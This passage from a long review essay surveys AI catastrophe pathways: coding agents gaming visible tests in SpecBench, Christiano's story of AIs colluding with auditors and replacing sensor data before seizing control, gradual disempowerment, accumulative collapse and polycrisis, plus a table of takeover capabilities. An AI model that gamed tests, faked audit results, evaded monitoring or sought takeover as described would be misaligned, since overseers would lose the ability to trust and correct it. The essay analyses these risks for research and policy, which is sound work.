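Some evidence suggests that the problem grows with the size of the job. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 projects, from a small data-reading tool to an entire operating system. The agents could see one set of tests but not a second, which checked whether the parts worked together. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests and worse on the hidden ones. Among the worst cases, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent's "compiler" was 2,900 lines of memorised answers. But many of the other failures could have been honest mistakes, and stronger models had smaller gaps.

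Zhao and colleagues could measure the gap only because they had kept some tests hidden. An economy has no hidden set of correct answers, so similar gaps might go unnoticed there. Courts, journalists and angry customers might still expose them, but none of these experiments included such checks.

Part two has even less support. A model that cheats on a test doesn't necessarily seek influence, although the agents that cheated together in July did try to get access they might need later.

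### Correcting the measure

One objection is that people won't put up with bad results forever. In the burglary example, the city could ask residents about break-ins. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) accepts that in most fields, later research or real-world experience often reveals mistakes, though it argues that AI alignment research is an exception. Companies also have a reason to fix the problem, because customers don't want software that cheats.

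In 2021 Christiano wrote a second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which people do nearly everything they should do according to this objection. An AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to fake a good quarter. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can make the messages from the city look fine. People fix each problem by penalising fraud they discover later, auditing the auditors and installing many more cameras.

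This works for years, but AI gradually takes over building the cameras, carrying out the audits and designing the regulations. People can no longer tell whether a factory makes weapons without asking another AI. If they take the factory apart, they find machines they don't understand. Some AI auditors always report that there is no problem, while others, trained to be more suspicious, always report one but can't explain it. In the end, the AIs seize the sensors and permanently replace their data with good news. They kill or otherwise stop anyone who tries to intervene.

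Christiano didn't think this was the most likely outcome. He described it as a world where alignment is harder than he expected and society handles AI better than he expected. He thought the story would be much less frightening if the changes took decades, because people would have more time to solve the problems.

Luo and colleagues show on a small scale how people can rely on AI to check AI without losing control of the process. They used language models to look for cheating in 3,810 successful runs, far more than they could easily have read themselves. Two of the researchers also judged 39 runs by hand. They agreed on 31, and the AI judges gave the same verdict on all 31. When the team repaired some of the tests, blocking one route to the answers sometimes left another open, so they had to test the repairs with new agents. They eventually found repairs that held. The reply that people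 will correct bad measures is convincing as long as they can still do this kind of spot check, and Christiano's second story describes what happens when they can't.

People might also see the problem but be unable to act. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano compared widespread use of AI to handing the world's work to 100 billion new employees. After a while, nobody else would be left to do the work, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to reverse the decision. In his second story, a country that shuts down its automated economy while other countries keep theirs becomes militarily irrelevant.

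A few governments might still be able to force a slowdown if their AI advisers told them the truth about the danger. Another researcher pointed out to Critch that the United States, its allies and China control much of the world economy and already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than human extinction. Critch was less confident. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance this century that competition would lead societies to give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3%.

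Critch and Russell want institutions that would monitor automated economic activity around the world and regularly assess whether people could still shut it down or redirect it. These assessments would give governments a warning before they lost the ability to act, if inspectors could verify the results without relying on the systems they were inspecting.

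## Gradual disempowerment

In Critch's story, companies drift from what their owners want because the software running them has slightly wrong objectives. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the future even if each AI did what its operator asked.

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues first made this argument in January 2025. It reached a general audience in October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, in which one researcher calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem".

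### Why institutions serve people

People influence governments and companies by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions can't run without them. A government that treats its citizens badly enough loses taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company that mistreats its staff has trouble hiring.

If AI can do all of this work more cheaply, institutions no longer need people to do it, and people have only their votes and purchases to protect them. Managers and ministers keep choosing the cheaper or better option because they fall behind if they don't, so this can happen without any AI plotting against anyone.

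Kulveit makes a strong version of the claim in a blog post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. He writes that "most of the reason" civilisation serves human interests, to the extent that it does, is that humans are extremely useful to it. Much of the dispute is about how far human welfare depends on this usefulness. If laws and elections would protect people even when their work was no longer needed, mass unemployment is mainly a problem of distributing money.

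### The economy, culture and the state

Companies make what people with money want, and most people get their money from wages. AI could take over the jobs first and then the decisions about what to build, buy and invest in. People without wages would have less influence over what the economy produces. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that there could eventually be pressure to stop supporting people at all. The resources that support one "legacy human" might run millions of virtual beings that seem more deserving, so supporting the human could start to look irresponsible.

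Competition between cultures has been a safeguard against harmful ideas, because a culture that stopped its members from working or raising children tended to lose out to others. Once AI does the work, a society could adopt ideas that are terrible for people and its economy would keep running. People now create and spread songs, news and ideologies, but AI systems would come to produce much of what people read and watch, and could exploit their psychological weaknesses.

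The state needs taxes and people to carry out its orders, and some of those people may refuse. AI could replace the officials, soldiers and police. Politicians might still sign the laws but rely on AI to recommend them, draft them and interpret existing law. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that an AI-enhanced security apparatus could hold off a revolution.

A loss in one area can speed up losses in the others. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying and media. Voters who come to see human decisions as slow and unreliable will accept more automation, and politicians will then regulate it less. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts in culture, because people get the values they use to govern everything else from it. Its main evidence is that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but researchers still disagree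 about the size of those effects.

The researcher Tom Davidson, who wrote the most detailed critique, asked why this spiral would harm people. If the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another and start out serving people fairly well, why wouldn't they keep each other that way? Kulveit answers that when people are needed less, all three serve them less well at once. That makes sense, but it means the spiral can only speed up a process that starts with AI replacing people.

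### A government that doesn't need wages

As an invented example, suppose a government today gets 80% of its revenue from taxing wages and what workers buy with them, and 5% from AI companies. After automation, it gets 10% from those taxes and 85% from AI companies. It then has less financial incentive to serve workers and more to serve AI companies.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
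| Revenue lost if a quarter of workers strike for a year | 20% | 2.5% |
| Revenue lost if AI companies move a quarter of their business abroad | about 1% | about 21% |

After automation, the government can wait out a general strike, which would once have been an emergency, but it can hardly risk annoying the AI companies. Schools and hospitals also no longer pay for themselves in part, because that depended on healthy, educated workers earning more and paying more tax. Citizens still have the same votes and the same right to protest, but the government loses much less by ignoring them.

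Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' earnings. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the automated state to countries that depend on oil revenue, and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, but Saudi Arabia still fits the argument because its government gives citizens jobs and subsidies while allowing them very little say in government. Norway is the obvious counterexample, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

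The paper recommends that governments tax AI use soon, while they still have a reason to share the money. Acting early fits the Norwegian example. But the tax would make governments rely more on AI and less on wages for their income, and that dependence causes the problem. Much would therefore depend on who controlled the money afterwards.

### When dependence becomes loss of control

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how growing dependence on AI could lead to a passive loss of control. Once AI runs some operations, everything moves faster, and people need more AI to keep up. Eventually nobody can remove AI from essential services and markets without risking the collapse of those systems. The paper compares this to the power grid, which nobody can switch off without immense harm.

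People depend completely on the grid, but they can still replace its managers, change its prices and rewrite its rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people delegate decisions all the time, and treats this as an existential matter only if they lose their influence and permanently lose any realistic means of regaining it. By this definition, people could be numerous and rich and still be disempowered.

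Kulveit and colleagues call the result an existential catastrophe because they expect the loss of influence to be effectively irreversible. People's lives afterward could also be far from comfortable. At the extreme, the paper compares people to "cattle in an industrial farm".

Gradual disempowerment is less obviously a form of misalignment. A bank's AI might make money for the bank, and a ministry's AI might carry out the ministry's policy, exactly as instructed, while the economy or the state as a whole stops matching human wishes. In AI 2027, by contrast, people hand over authority to an AI that is deceiving them.

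### Owners and kings

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people could lose their wages and still receive the economy's income, because by default humans own the factories, shares and data centres. All income goes to these owners if AIs earn no wages. If AIs do earn wages, competition should push their pay down to roughly what it costs to run them, because companies can quickly build more computers and run more AIs. Governments could tax anything AIs earn above that cost.

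Davidson expects wealth to become much more concentrated and considers that a serious danger. But if a few very rich people ran the world, some humans would still hold power. To spread ownership, he suggests that governments could give everyone some of the revenue from taxing AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns.

Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. The proposal therefore relies more on the state just as the state has less reason to care about ordinary people. Another reply, written on his behalf while he was away, pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

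Kulveit also doubts that legal ownership guarantees control. His example is Britain's tax authority, which is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago the king had a lot of say over customs revenue and could spend it, but today he can't. Duvenaud gave a similar example in the same interview. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but it mostly missed out on the wealth that industrialization created.

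A commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, James II lost his throne, and later British kings gave up power knowing what had happened to the others. The commenter thought this looked more like an ordinary AI takeover, with violence in some countries and surrender in the rest. That is a fair reading of the kings, but the aristocracy is a better precedent for gradual disempowerment because much of its decline was economic. Still, many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, so their decline shows how a group can lose its dominance without permanently losing all influence.

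### Would votes be enough?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, proposes a corporate form for AI agents. It considers the objection that such companies would end up controlling much of the economy, and answers that governments could tax them and redistribute the money, and that people would "retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI".

Kulveit calls it a shell game when people answer a worry about one part of society by relying on another. When asked about the economy, they say the state will redistribute wealth. When asked why the state would do that, they point to democratic culture, and when asked what protects the culture, they go back to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but none covers the case where AI weakens all these protections together.

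Votes can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet rich democracies treat them generously, largely because they vote. But pensioners live alongside workers who expect to grow old themselves, and who could strike or disobey if a government cancelled elections. No democracy has yet had an electorate in which almost nobody could resist in these ways.

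### Advice from an aligned AI

Davidson's strongest argument is that it is hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would all let themselves lose power. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. If alignment works, these people will have truthful, superhuman advisers telling them that they are about to lose everything. They also deal with each other repeatedly, so they have good reasons to cooperate.

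Kulveit thinks this misunderstands whom the AI would be aligned to. A company or government would build the AI to serve that institution, not to be "a faithful representative of you, personally, run in your garage", and the person nominally in charge is often more like the institution's servant. If a government's AIs serve the state, officials may end up approving whatever the AIs propose. If the AIs serve the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship.

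Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals, which is a good reply. An institution can frustrate its leaders, but it's harder to believe that those leaders would accept losing power permanently after a reliable adviser had warned them.

One author answered that leaders might accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI could do whatever it wanted. Each leader who accepted would pressure the others to accept, because those who refused would fall behind right away. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate could disagree about how to divide the gains.

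Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, with hundreds more adapting their models. In his scenario, customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant risks. Truthful AIs make their developers look bad, so fewer companies offer them, and people treat warnings as attacks from a rival camp. The AIs aren't seeking power, but they are somewhat misaligned, and they use more and more resources for things that people don't value.

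He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Companies would need their AIs to be truthful wherever someone could check, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. An AI that was only slightly misaligned could also help fix the problem, since people could put millions of copies to work on alignment. If alignment really is solved, he guesses that everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

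People who rely on advice can also stop checking it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI that can only talk. Its influence grows as its user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers affect how quickly that happens. A developer might test the AI before release and find that no single answer could do much harm, but the amount of harm an answer could do will change with use. This result is theoretical and doesn't establish how quickly real ministers or executives would stop checking.

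### Could societies change course?

Gradual disempowerment would be slow, which would give people time to see it coming. Davidson argues that they will understand the problem much better once it begins, so they can leave most of the work on it until then.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds that people would resist. He criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse and for treating the public as onlookers. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811–1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. This time many of the threatened workers are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also thinks disempowerment is unlikely to proceed uniformly worldwide, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United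 States does, and China's government controls both its companies and public debate more tightly.

These are good reasons to doubt a smooth decline. But Jedlička's examples also partly support Kulveit's argument. The writers had power because the studios still needed their scripts. The Luddites had much less power, and the machines stayed. If strikes work only while employers need the strikers, people can't safely wait until the problem is obvious. Differences between countries help only if the cautious ones can stay competitive or persuade the others to slow down.

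Kulveit concedes that his scenario matters most if no rapid loss of control happens first. He adds that gradual disempowerment makes coups more likely, which fits the example of a government that no longer needs its citizens' obedience.

### What the labour share can show

The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, with most of the rest going to owners. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, the American figure has never been lower. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, notes that the record goes back to 1947 and that the share was 63.9% in early 2000. (Headlines often call this a share of GDP or national income, but the series covers businesses outside farming and leaves out government.)

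More than half of the fall in the US labor share since 2000 happened over a decade before ChatGPT, too early to be the first stage of the scenario. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010.

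The fall in US workers' share of GDP has many possible explanations besides AI. *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) lists automation, globalisation and weaker unions. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco says that the country's surprising productivity gains so far predate AI. The share can also fall without anyone losing a job, because a jump in profits lowers it even if workers' pay is rising. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose 9% between the first and second quarters of 2026.

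AI may have contributed to the latest drop in the labour share, but the total can't separate AI's effect from that of other causes. Even if AI had clearly caused the drop, Davidson's objection would still apply, because the labour share measures how income is divided between workers and owners, and owners are people too. In his scenario, the labour share falls to zero and humans still receive all the income.

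### Evidence on delegation

A more direct sign would be people letting AI make decisions they used to make themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their values. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, helped write the gradual disempowerment paper.

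Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some other conversations, users asked for the exact wording of messages to romantic partners and seemed to send them unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but only in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. A change in who gave ratings could explain the rise, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause. Users also rated these cases more highly than average. Because companies often train models on what users like, this gives some support to the market for flattering AI that Davidson imagines.

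The study by Sharma and colleagues mostly measures the potential for harm in single conversations. They link it to gradual disempowerment by suggesting that people working with AI will outcompete people working without it, and that if AI distorts its users' judgement, more of the economy's work will stop reflecting human values. They haven't shown that this is happening.

Inside companies, the change so far looks more ordinary. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes MIT research at over 20 firms, where staff were shifting towards supervision. A supervisor can still overrule the AI, so this move isn't disempowerment in itself. It would be more worrying if a company wanted to take work back from the AI but nobody there still knew how to do it.

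## Small harms that add up to collapse

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, describes an accumulative pathway, in which lesser harms gradually weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. This differs from gradual disempowerment, in which society keeps running but stops serving people. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative pathway to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a large total.

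Some definitions of catastrophe exclude this pathway. The philosopher Toby Ord defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events", and Kasirzadeh thinks this definition has led people to overlook the pathway.

### The perfect storm

Her scenario takes place in 2040, when AI assistants help people make decisions and keep them company, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", after the harms that build up in it:

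- **Manipulation.** Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible. AI assistants keep up the pressure and adapt to how each person responds.
- **Insecurity.** Criminals link hijacked household devices into botnets that attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can't tell whether a message from someone they trust is genuine.
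- **Surveillance and lost trust.** Democracies and authoritarian states both watch their citizens, who start to censor themselves.
- **Economic disruption.** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technology and finance.
- **Rights violations.** AI profiling discriminates against some people, and often nobody has to answer for it.

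Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order. The turmoil also exposes AI flaws that had seemed minor, and hospitals and communications networks begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

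The trigger is awkward for Kasirzadeh's argument. She holds that a fragile society could collapse after a modest disturbance, but an attack that leaves billions of people without power would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The slow harms matter in this story mostly because they make recovery harder. (The deadlier pathogens play no part in the collapse.)

### How a society runs out of resilience

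Kasirzadeh explains the collapse with systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. She traces a catastrophe through four stages:

1. Disturbance. Something small goes wrong, such as a bug in one AI model.
2. Spread. The problem passes to other systems that depend on the first, as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid.
3. Amplification. Errors grow as other systems build on them, or feed back and make the original problem worse. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
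4. Threshold. Past a certain point, a small extra push changes the whole system abruptly, like a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

As an invented illustration, suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience. Each ordinary shock, such as a bank failure or a wave of fraud, removes 12 points, and repairs restore 8 before the next shock. If resilience falls below 50, the organisations that do the repairs stop working and the society can't recover. A large attack on the power grid removes 30 points.

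| Ordinary shocks so far | Resilience | After one more ordinary shock | After a grid attack instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 88 | 70 |
| 5 | 80 | 68 | 50 |
| 6 | 76 | 64 | 46 (collapse) |
| 10 | 60 | 48 (collapse) | 30 (collapse) |

At first the society easily survives a grid attack. After six ordinary shocks, the same attack destroys it. Without any attack, the eleventh ordinary shock destroys it, although that shock is no bigger than the first. With amplification, each shock would also do more damage than the last, so the society would collapse sooner.

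All this depends on people repairing less than they lose. Suppose instead that they learn from experience, so that repairs restore 8 points the first time, 9 the second, 10 the third and so on. Resilience then never settles below 90, and after the fifth shock it starts to rise. Kasirzadeh gives no figures for the losses or the repairs, but her diagram of the pathway shows temporary recoveries within an overall decline.

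Jedlička disputes this assumption, objecting that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. But he also thinks fear of advanced AI could divide societies into organised camps for and against it, and that this conflict could be among the most serious disruptions. Public resistance might therefore repair some of the damage or cause further disruption.

### One source or many

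Kasirzadeh contrasts the two pathways in three ways:

| | Decisive pathway | Accumulative pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems that each cause local problems |
| Pattern of spread | Quickly reaches nearly every important system | Moves through particular groups of connected systems |
| Course of the catastrophe | Accelerates in one direction | Disruptions interact and build up until something triggers a collapse |

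In the paperclip story, the machine acquires computers, becomes more capable, and so can acquire more computers. Nothing limits this growth the way a shortage of prey eventually limits predators in nature. In the accumulative pathway, society does counteract the harms, but less effectively each time.

The two pathways can overlap. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that AIs might slowly accumulate power and then suddenly destroy humanity, much as they do in AI 2027. Writers also define the pathways differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "decisive" for any rapid collapse with a clear trigger, even if the underlying weakness built up slowly, so the perfect storm counts as decisive under its definition.

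### Watching for the build-up

Kasirzadeh recommends guarding against a decisive catastrophe through central control similar to nuclear non-proliferation agreements, with international monitoring of advanced AI, strict development rules and a coordinated emergency response. For an accumulative catastrophe, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for trouble building up across many banks. Governments could combine the two approaches.

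She also wants researchers to stop treating existential risk and everyday harms as separate subjects. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he didn't consider "existentially serious". If everyday harms can add up to a collapse, people on both sides of that divide have reason to monitor the same things.

Kate Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, argues in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that a halt in AI progress wouldn't remove the accumulative risk. The risk comes from how widely people use AI and how closely they connect it to everything else, so it could keep growing even if AI stopped improving.

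Vredenburgh models this kind of collapse on a financial crisis. For decades banks reduced their cash reserves, and for a long time this did little visible harm because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Small failures therefore didn't prompt stricter rules, and the system seemed sound until reserves fell past a tipping point. This pattern weakens the hope that a serious but survivable accident will shock governments into action.

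Governments may not act in advance either. Under the precautionary principle, decision-makers should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. But suppose that each of 100 new uses of AI independently adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Together they add nearly 10%, but a government that considers them one at a time sees a large benefit and a tiny risk in each. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will look at the total, given how they have handled climate change.

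### Would a collapse be permanent?

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or permanently ruining its prospects. Kasirzadeh answers this objection by arguing that the modern world is much more closely connected than any past civilisation. Covid-19, for example, began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

That is a good reason to think a collapse could be worldwide, but it doesn't show that one would be permanent. Covid disrupted societies around the world, and they still recovered from most of it. A worldwide collapse would leave few undamaged countries to help the others rebuild, which is a reason to expect a slower recovery but not a permanent collapse.

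*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the two questions. The existential risk from a catastrophe is the chance that the catastrophe happens, multiplied by the chance that humanity then permanently loses its prospects. If those chances were 10% and 5%, for example, the existential risk would be 0.5%. Kasirzadeh's scenario mostly supports the first number. She mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulating harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential, and her argument supports that version much better. (Survivors of a severe collapse would still be vulnerable to the next disaster, as RAND's researchers warned.)

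### Can anyone predict it?

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects well enough to predict anything. She replies that this complexity is an advantage, because it makes her model more realistic than the paperclip story and encourages people to look for early warning signs.

Kasirzadeh's model may be realistic, but it can't be used for prediction yet because she leaves finding the thresholds for collapse to future research. Until somebody finds them, almost any bad news is consistent with the model. A rise in AI-assisted fraud, for example, might mean that society is wearing down, or that banks are getting the practice they need to stop it.

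*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual harms are harder to recognise and trace to a cause, but no less important. This is true, though the same difficulty also makes it hard to tell a hidden harm from one that doesn't exist.

Vredenburgh offers a more practical approach based on stress tests, which became an important tool for central banks after the 2008 financial crisis. These tests assess whether a bank could still meet its obligations after a sudden shock, so regulators don't have to predict when the shock will come. A similar test might estimate how long a hospital could treat patients if its AI supplier failed. Vredenburgh says such tests for whole social systems need much more work.

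Recovery times, at least, can be measured. After the CrowdStrike update of 2024, nearly all the crashed computers were working again within about ten days. If similar outages started to take much longer to fix, that would be evidence for Kasirzadeh's hypothesis.

### Who does the harm?

People do much of the damage in Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario on purpose. Propagandists use deepfakes, criminals hijack devices, and governments spy on their citizens. Kasirzadeh calls the final cyberattack "orchestrated" but doesn't say who launched it. If people did, most of the important steps in the scenario are cases of misuse.

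Misalignment plays a smaller part, through AI assistants that manipulate people and automated trading systems that interact in ways nobody intended. The AI failures after the blackout are also unintended, but they look more like ordinary errors than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

Chin classifies accumulative loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. The perfect storm scenario involves many AI systems, but its spies and criminals act intentionally. *The AI Risk Spectrum* separates sudden systemic failures from misalignment, because these failures come from interactions between systems and don't require any one AI to have harmful goals. So the perfect storm scenario better illustrates how AI could contribute to a catastrophe than how a misaligned AI could cause one.

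### Crises that worsen one another

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) connects the slow harms to misalignment more directly. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales, a researcher at Oxford, makes three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these will do much more damage together than separately, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. He argues that this scenario is plausible enough to investigate, as NASA investigates how a space mission might fail, but not that it is likely.

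The starting assumptions are fairly mild. No single country or company dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and nobody builds an AI that pursues its goal without limit, like the paperclip machine.

Bales supports the claim about interaction with four ways in which harms could leave society less able to respond:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest. People who see no way into the elite try to overthrow it, and the state grows weaker.
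- Constant emergencies use up money and staff. At the peaks of the Covid pandemic, Britain's health system had little capacity to spare.
- Rich people can retreat to private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to fix things have less reason to do so.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

Each of these is a reason repairs might fall short of losses, as Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires. But Bales deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong, and acknowledges that some interactions would help. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation of AI, which could also reduce other harms. The argument makes a polycrisis plausible but doesn't show that the harmful interactions would outweigh the helpful ones.

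Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could become an existential catastrophe. A few people or countries could gain extreme power, society could hand its central decisions to AI, or AI systems could take over. The objection about permanence is weaker against the first two than against the perfect storm. A dictatorship with autonomous weapons and constant surveillance could keep itself in power for a very long time, whereas people in a ruined society would try to rebuild it.

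A takeover would also be easier during a polycrisis. An AI working for a powerful few might start with a great deal of power, and a divided, exhausted society would be slower to notice the danger and agree on a response. The AI could then succeed with less ability, and it would need less desire for power to try, because the risk would be lower. Bales compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Americas, which some historians think was easier where power was already concentrated, because a single strike could capture it.

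People in the Sable story are implausibly passive. Their passivity would be easier to believe if years of other crises had worn them out. But Bales says a polycrisis isn't an independent argument for expecting a takeover, since someone still has to explain why an AI would want one.

### Losing control without an AI gaining it

Most accounts of loss of control concern an AI that people can't restrain. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can also lose control without any AI gaining it. The paper defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people are in control if they can reliably get things such as food, even if they don't directly control every AI.

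AI can interfere with any of the things people need to stay in control. People have to be able to choose and change goals, notice what is happening, decide what to do and act on it. They also need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the different parts of an organisation need compatible goals.

Capacity is the closest link to Kasirzadeh's idea of resilience. A company that can easily answer one complaint may be unable to answer 1,000 at once, and AI makes it easy to produce that many. Fake evidence is far easier to generate than it is for courts to check. AI-written papers have also overwhelmed moderators at arXiv, an archive where researchers share their work, even though no AI was trying to take it over. arXiv responded by refusing computer science surveys that hadn't already passed peer review.

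Many organisations can also lose control at the same time. By late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied an estimated 88% of the language-model services that businesses built into their own software. A fault at one supplier could disrupt thousands of businesses at once without giving anyone more control. Chin and colleagues suggest stricter obligations for the largest AI companies, similar to the extra capital that regulators require the most important banks to hold.

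People's reactions can also make a minor technical failure worse. In a hypothetical example, an AI system that monitors a border becomes unreliable, so the government sends troops while engineers repair it. The neighbouring country sees this as aggression, and war follows.

This definition of losing control is very broad, since even missing a train counts. Chin and colleagues accept that such losses are common and think the important question is whether people can recover from them. They give the example of the Titanic, which could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but not with five.

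Many of their real cases resemble the four-compartment ship. The payments company Klarna cut its customer service staff too far in favour of AI, found that quality had dropped, and started hiring people again. Such cases show that AI far below superintelligence can make people lose some control, but not that separate losses combine faster than people can repair them, as they would have to for the collapse Kasirzadeh describes.

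## The capabilities each pathway needs

Kasirzadeh's perfect storm could happen with AI not much better than today's, while Sable needs nearly every dangerous skill that safety researchers test for. The table compares all nine cases. "Yes" means the pathway fails without the ability, "Helps" means the ability makes it faster or more likely, and "No" means the pathway works without it. Few of the published accounts list their requirements, so most of these ratings are judgements based on the plot. The row for the Hugging Face attack covers Cotra's route from that attack to a takeover.

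| Pathway | Long-term planning | Deception | Persuasion | Hacking | Self-replication | AI research | Coordination | Control of physical systems | What people must grant | Speed | Last chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence (Sable) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Public release, then most of the world's AI chips | About three years | Before the plague makes people depend on it |
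| AI 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Design of its own successor, then a role in government and weapons programmes | Under three years from Agent-4 | About the end of 2027 |
| RAND's extinction test | Yes | Yes | Helps | Helps | No | No | No | Yes | Weapons, chemical plants or robots | Depends on the weapon | Before it can run without human maintainers |
| Developers' eight pathways | Helps | Yes | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | No | Code, experiments and training data inside AI companies | Quick sabotage, harm perhaps years later | Before a later model inherits the damage |
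| Hugging Face attack, extended to a takeover | Yes | Yes | Helps | Yes | Helps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Company computers, then AI research, then armies | Foothold possible by early 2027, takeover undated | Before hidden agents control the training of newer models |
| Spread across the internet | Helps | Helps | No | Yes | Yes | No | Helps | Helps | Very little | 30–60 minutes per copy in tests | While people can remove copies faster than they spread |
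| Automated economies | Helps | Helps | Helps | No | No | No | No | Helps | Companies, audits and regulation | Usually years | While people can still check results themselves |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | Helps | No | No | No | No | Yes | Most paid work, then most decisions | Slow | While institutions still need people's work |
| Small harms that add up | No | No | Helps | Helps | No | No | No | Helps | AI in homes, hospitals, finance and power grids | Slow build-up, then sudden collapse | While repairs keep up with the damage |

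Sable needs all eight abilities because it has to steal most of what it uses, build it, or get it by tricking people. In gradual disempowerment, people willingly hand over the same kind of power, so the AI doesn't need to steal or hide anything.

An AI with the right permissions can also do without some skills. Agent-4 never has to hack anything, because OpenBrain has already given it computers and the job of designing its successor. An AI spreading across the internet has almost no permissions, so it depends on hacking into computers.

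Decisive pathways therefore tend to require a more capable AI, while accumulative ones require people to depend more on AI. Some accumulative pathways still need very capable AI. Gradual disempowerment, for example, needs AI that does most jobs better or more cheaply than people do, and the eight skills don't include this ordinary competence. Companies are trying to build AI with that competence and customers want to buy it, whereas a company that found its model was good at deceiving people would try to fix the problem.

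### Grading the evidence

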